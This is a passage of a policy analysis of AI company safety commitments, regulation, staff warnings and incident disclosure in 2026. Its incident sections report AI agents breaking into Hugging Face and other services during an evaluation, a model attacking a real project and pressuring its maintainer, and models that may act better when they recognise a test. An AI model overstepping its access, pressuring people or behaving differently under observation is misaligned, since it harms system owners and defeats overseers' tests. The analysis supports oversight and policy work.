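Anthropic used to promise to pause training if its models became too powerful to control. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, Axios reported. Anthropic explains in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It now separates its own plans from a more ambitious list of measures that it thinks the whole industry should take, and it won't commit to following that list if other developers don't. One measure on the list would limit what even a company's chief executive can do with its models.

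OpenAI has a similar exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts, announces the change and judges that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival. Even if every developer met that last condition, safeguards could fall to just above those of the least careful company.

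GovAI's assessment defends Anthropic's change on balance, because honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. That is reasonable, but a promise that is hard to break also gives safety staff more to point to in an argument with their managers than a public goal does. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but frequent revision makes it hard for outsiders to know which version a company will follow when it faces a difficult decision.

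On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This was close to what the company had earlier declined to promise. Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists Anthropic's voluntary actions alongside proposals for legislation. The pause does not necessarily cover training, and because it is voluntary, Anthropic can end it when it likes. Developers who try to slow down together also face antitrust risk. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Amodei's earlier call to slow down had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

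### What governments can enforce

| Rule | What it asks for | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, and document the work | The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
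| White House accord of September 2026 | Four commitments, one of them to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty |

California's law mostly holds a company to its own framework, so a developer that skipped a review it had promised there would be breaking the law. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The fine is also small. At $1 million, it would be less than a thousandth of 1% of the about $131 billion Anthropic had on hand when it filed its prospectus.

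Under the EU's AI Act, a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover could owe $1.5 billion in fines. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

These rules have also widened what OpenAI assesses. The company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The EU code includes harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers it, although the company describes its approach as exploratory. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

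A company does not need either government's approval to release a model, and it makes the first judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI must at least write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgement, which gives a regulator a record to examine after an accident.

President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding". Turner, Scorah and Koch object that under a voluntary system a company shares only what it wants to. An outside evaluator could still be a valuable source of information that the chief executive doesn't control. A company that meant to keep this commitment could write it into the framework it publishes under SB 53, and California could then probably enforce it.

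### Why a model is harder to check than a bank balance

OpenAI and Anthropic already have much of what the startups lacked. FTX had no working risk management, and Theranos hid its test results from investors. OpenAI and Anthropic employ people to look for dangers and publish many of the results, including some embarrassing ones. A director at either company could find out who is responsible for model safety by asking.

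But any estimate of how dangerous the model is would be much less certain. Two honest people comparing FTX's wallets with its customers' balances would have found the same shortfall. OpenAI, by contrast, treats its test results as a minimum for what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out. Suppose a model never tries to break a security rule in 3,000 test tasks. If it would actually try once in every 1,000 tasks on average, the chance of seeing no attempts is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so testers can't confidently exclude a rate that high. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day would make about 1,000 attempts.

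The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Unlike a blood analyzer running a control sample, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may do this more often than the company believes. More tests of the same kind won't solve this problem, so reviewers also need to examine how the model behaves in real work. Some of the evidence therefore arrives only after someone has decided to let people use the model.

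## Staff warnings and incident disclosure at AI companies

Evidence of danger helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, such as a director, a regulator or the owner of a system that a model has attacked. At Theranos, FTX and Uber, it often got no further than a manager or a company lawyer. AI companies employ many people who worry openly about their products, which might help such evidence reach the right people. In the autumn of 2026, however, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with public warnings, and a news agency revealed an incident that OpenAI had known about for weeks.

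### The exit agreements that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The agreement was tied to their shares, so a former employee who spoke out could lose a lot of money, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Such agreements are also hard for outsiders to discover, because a former employee may breach one by complaining about it.

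In 2024, after the terms became public, Altman backed away from the threat to take back stock options, Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. OpenAI also said it would release former employees from their promises. That June, current and former employees published a letter asking for protection for people who warn about serious risks. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed it, credited OpenAI for the change but thought staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

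### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 (Huamani, 2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they thought no rival would be as careful, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

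Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have fully owned any of his shares in the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He therefore no longer had any shares whose price could rise because of talk about extinction, which sceptics sometimes say AI researchers use to make their products sound powerful.

He mostly offered a judgement about the whole industry, so there was no secret document or broken rule to check. Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means getting an AI far more capable than people to pursue the goals its developers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building AI because of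 commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Marks and Hubinger were both giving personal views. Anthropic's general answer to this criticism is the argument in its safety policy against pausing alone. Nobody can verify a figure like Hubinger's, but it isn't eccentric. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The posts show that two senior people at Anthropic felt able to say such things in public while working there.

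David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. On October 3, he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI relied on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appeared, and that it was rushing between launches without enough care. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

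OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. It had just done so twice, which gives the reply some support. But both pauses followed a failure or an unexpectedly capable model, which also fits Robinson's description of a company that fixes problems as they appear. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI dissolved four safety-focused teams in about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. A company can close a team and move its work elsewhere, so this may be less alarming than it sounds, but it makes it harder for other employees to know whom to tell about a problem.

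### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety employees

The public learned on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, researchers who had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said that its investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

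On October 8, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's leaders. They denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to The Information, a technology news site, and denied any wrongdoing in their contacts with METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. Each also described the reason OpenAI had given:

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | Employee's answer |
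|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was the technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She opened it by accident and reported it within minutes; she had earlier asked the IT staff to remove her access |

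Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang's further details come from Turner, Scorah and Koch, who side with the three.

OpenAI responded the next day that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It called its investigation thorough, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a number of violations by the three, but it has not published its specific reasons for the decisions.

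Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three or that Korbak's job included dealing with METR. Outsiders can't tell whether he or the others broke a rule, or whether OpenAI would have punished other staff for the same thing. A company whose models can break into other firms has good reason to control the details, but an outside auditor needs information that a company might prefer to keep confidential. OpenAI could largely avoid this argument in future by writing down what each auditor may see and who may share it. It said on October 9 that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

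The dismissals could discourage other warnings even if OpenAI's account is correct. Its remaining safety staff don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong, so they are safest telling outsiders as little as possible. OpenAI could reassure them without publishing private details. It could let someone independent, such as a member of the foundation's safety committee who isn't a company director, read the file and report whether it supports the dismissals.

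### How the public learned about the Hugging Face break-in

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face was the first to report the break-in by OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision. On July 21, the following week, OpenAI said that its own unreleased models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). More incidents came to light over the next two months:

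| When it became public | Incident | Who published it | When OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | July 21 at the latest |
| Late July | Access to four other online services | OpenAI | Late July at the latest |
| September 4 | Agents using a German-language wiki | Reuters | Weeks earlier, according to Reuters |
| September 16 | Six more cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour | OpenAI | September 16 at the latest |

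OpenAI was fairly quick to disclose what its agents did in July. About a week after accepting responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, it announced that the agents had breached other services too (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face*). *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) put the number at four. OpenAI published a full report on August 26 (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*). Five weeks is a reasonable time for an investigation of this size.

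OpenAI's silence about the wiki is harder to excuse. Its leaders had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it, according to the Reuters report described in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. They probably knew while the company was publishing its findings on Hugging Face, or soon afterwards. Readers of those findings could easily have assumed that they knew about all the serious incidents.

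OpenAI then confirmed the wiki incident and said it was "past time" for standards on reporting such behaviour. On September 16, it disclosed the six other cases and announced a new reporting process (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026; ABC News, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, 2026). Within ten days, The New York Times had reported incidents involving an Australian Medicare website and US government agency websites. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

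A company sometimes has good reason to delay a public announcement. If its model broke into a system through a flaw that the system's owner hasn't fixed, publishing the details could help criminals exploit it. But the company can still tell the owner and the authorities immediately. It is less clear what OpenAI told the authorities before they started asking. Turner, Scorah and Koch quote a social media post complaining that the company was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. On October 14, the FTC formally demanded documents on safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

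### Anthropic and the British test

Anthropic also had an incident that July, when its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to pressure the project's maintainer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. The institute said no harm resulted.

Both organisations published detailed accounts in October. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reran the scenario to find out why the model had behaved this way. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the repeated scenario, but their output also described it as a test more often, so the improvement may not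 carry over fully to real use.

These accounts were frank, although they took about three months to appear. Anthropic probably deserves only part of the credit, because the institute had run the test and had its own evidence, so Anthropic could not have kept the matter secret without the institute's help. The institute also had something embarrassing to admit, since it ran the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic and the institute therefore both had reasons to keep quiet, but each knew that the other could publish. OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so in that case the public depended much more on OpenAI and the victim for information.

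### Incidents that the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, where a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A break-in that injures nobody and costs $5 million falls far below that threshold.

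A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This part of the definition comes closer to the summer's events, but lawyers could dispute whether a model that breaks out of a test is still inside it. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". He would prefer a wider law to OpenAI's voluntary reporting.

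The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm. The Hugging Face break-in could count as a security breach, but a wiki full of agents doesn't fit either category cleanly, according to The Next Web. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a report whenever a model gets into a system without the system owner's permission, even if no one is hurt. That would produce some trivial reports, but regulators would see small failures before a large one. OpenAI has asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

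### Which warnings the law protects

SB 53 also bars companies from punishing some employees for warnings. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it protects only certain kinds of disclosure:

| What the employee does | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| Tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial |
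| Tells a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes, on the same condition |
| Reports that the company is violating SB 53 | Yes, if the report goes to one of the people above |
| Tells an outside auditor such as METR | Not specifically |
| Tells a journalist or posts a warning online | Not specifically |

If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for the way he talked to METR, SB 53 might not help him. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. This requirement resembles the direct route to the board that Covington recommended at Uber.

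Other laws fill some of the gaps. California generally protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a superior. Federal securities law protects people who tell the SEC that a company is misleading investors. Anthropic had to describe its risks in a prospectus, so an employee who thinks the company hid a danger can complain to the SEC.

All these laws work best when an employee can point to a broken rule or a specific catastrophic danger. Robinson complained that OpenAI works too fast, which may be true even if OpenAI is acting legally. But a law that protected every such complaint would also protect employees who reveal trade secrets or security details over an ordinary disagreement. A reasonable compromise would be to protect confidential disclosures to a regulator or an approved auditor, even when the employee can't show that the company broke a law.

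### How far the comparison with FTX and Uber goes

OpenAI's old exit agreements, like FTX's settlements with employees who had raised concerns, gave people a financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's agreements were broader, because the company threatened to take back shares from anyone who spoke against it, while FTX offered new money to particular people who had complained. But FTX's settlements helped to hide the theft of customers' money. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's agreements hid a crime, and the company withdrew them under public pressure.

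The 2026 dismissals look less like FTX, because Korbak, Balesni and Wang told their side publicly within about a week and OpenAI had to answer them. One similarity is that the company investigated its own critics and then asked others to trust the result. FTX's lawyers did worse by settling complaints without properly checking whether they were true.

OpenAI's silence about the wiki is the closest parallel to Uber's concealment of a 2016 data theft. In both cases, executives knew about a security incident and the public did not. But Uber hid the theft for a year, paid the hackers and misled the FTC. OpenAI's silence apparently lasted weeks, and there is no evidence that it paid anyone to keep quiet or lied to a regulator. Uber also had an accepted duty to tell the FTC about the theft, while OpenAI may have had no duty to tell anyone about the wiki.

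The FTC's demands in October may have changed OpenAI's and Anthropic's legal position. Uber's Joseph Sullivan was convicted for hiding the data theft while the FTC was already investigating the company. An AI executive who conceals an incident covered by the October demands could face a similar charge, even if no AI law required the company to report it.
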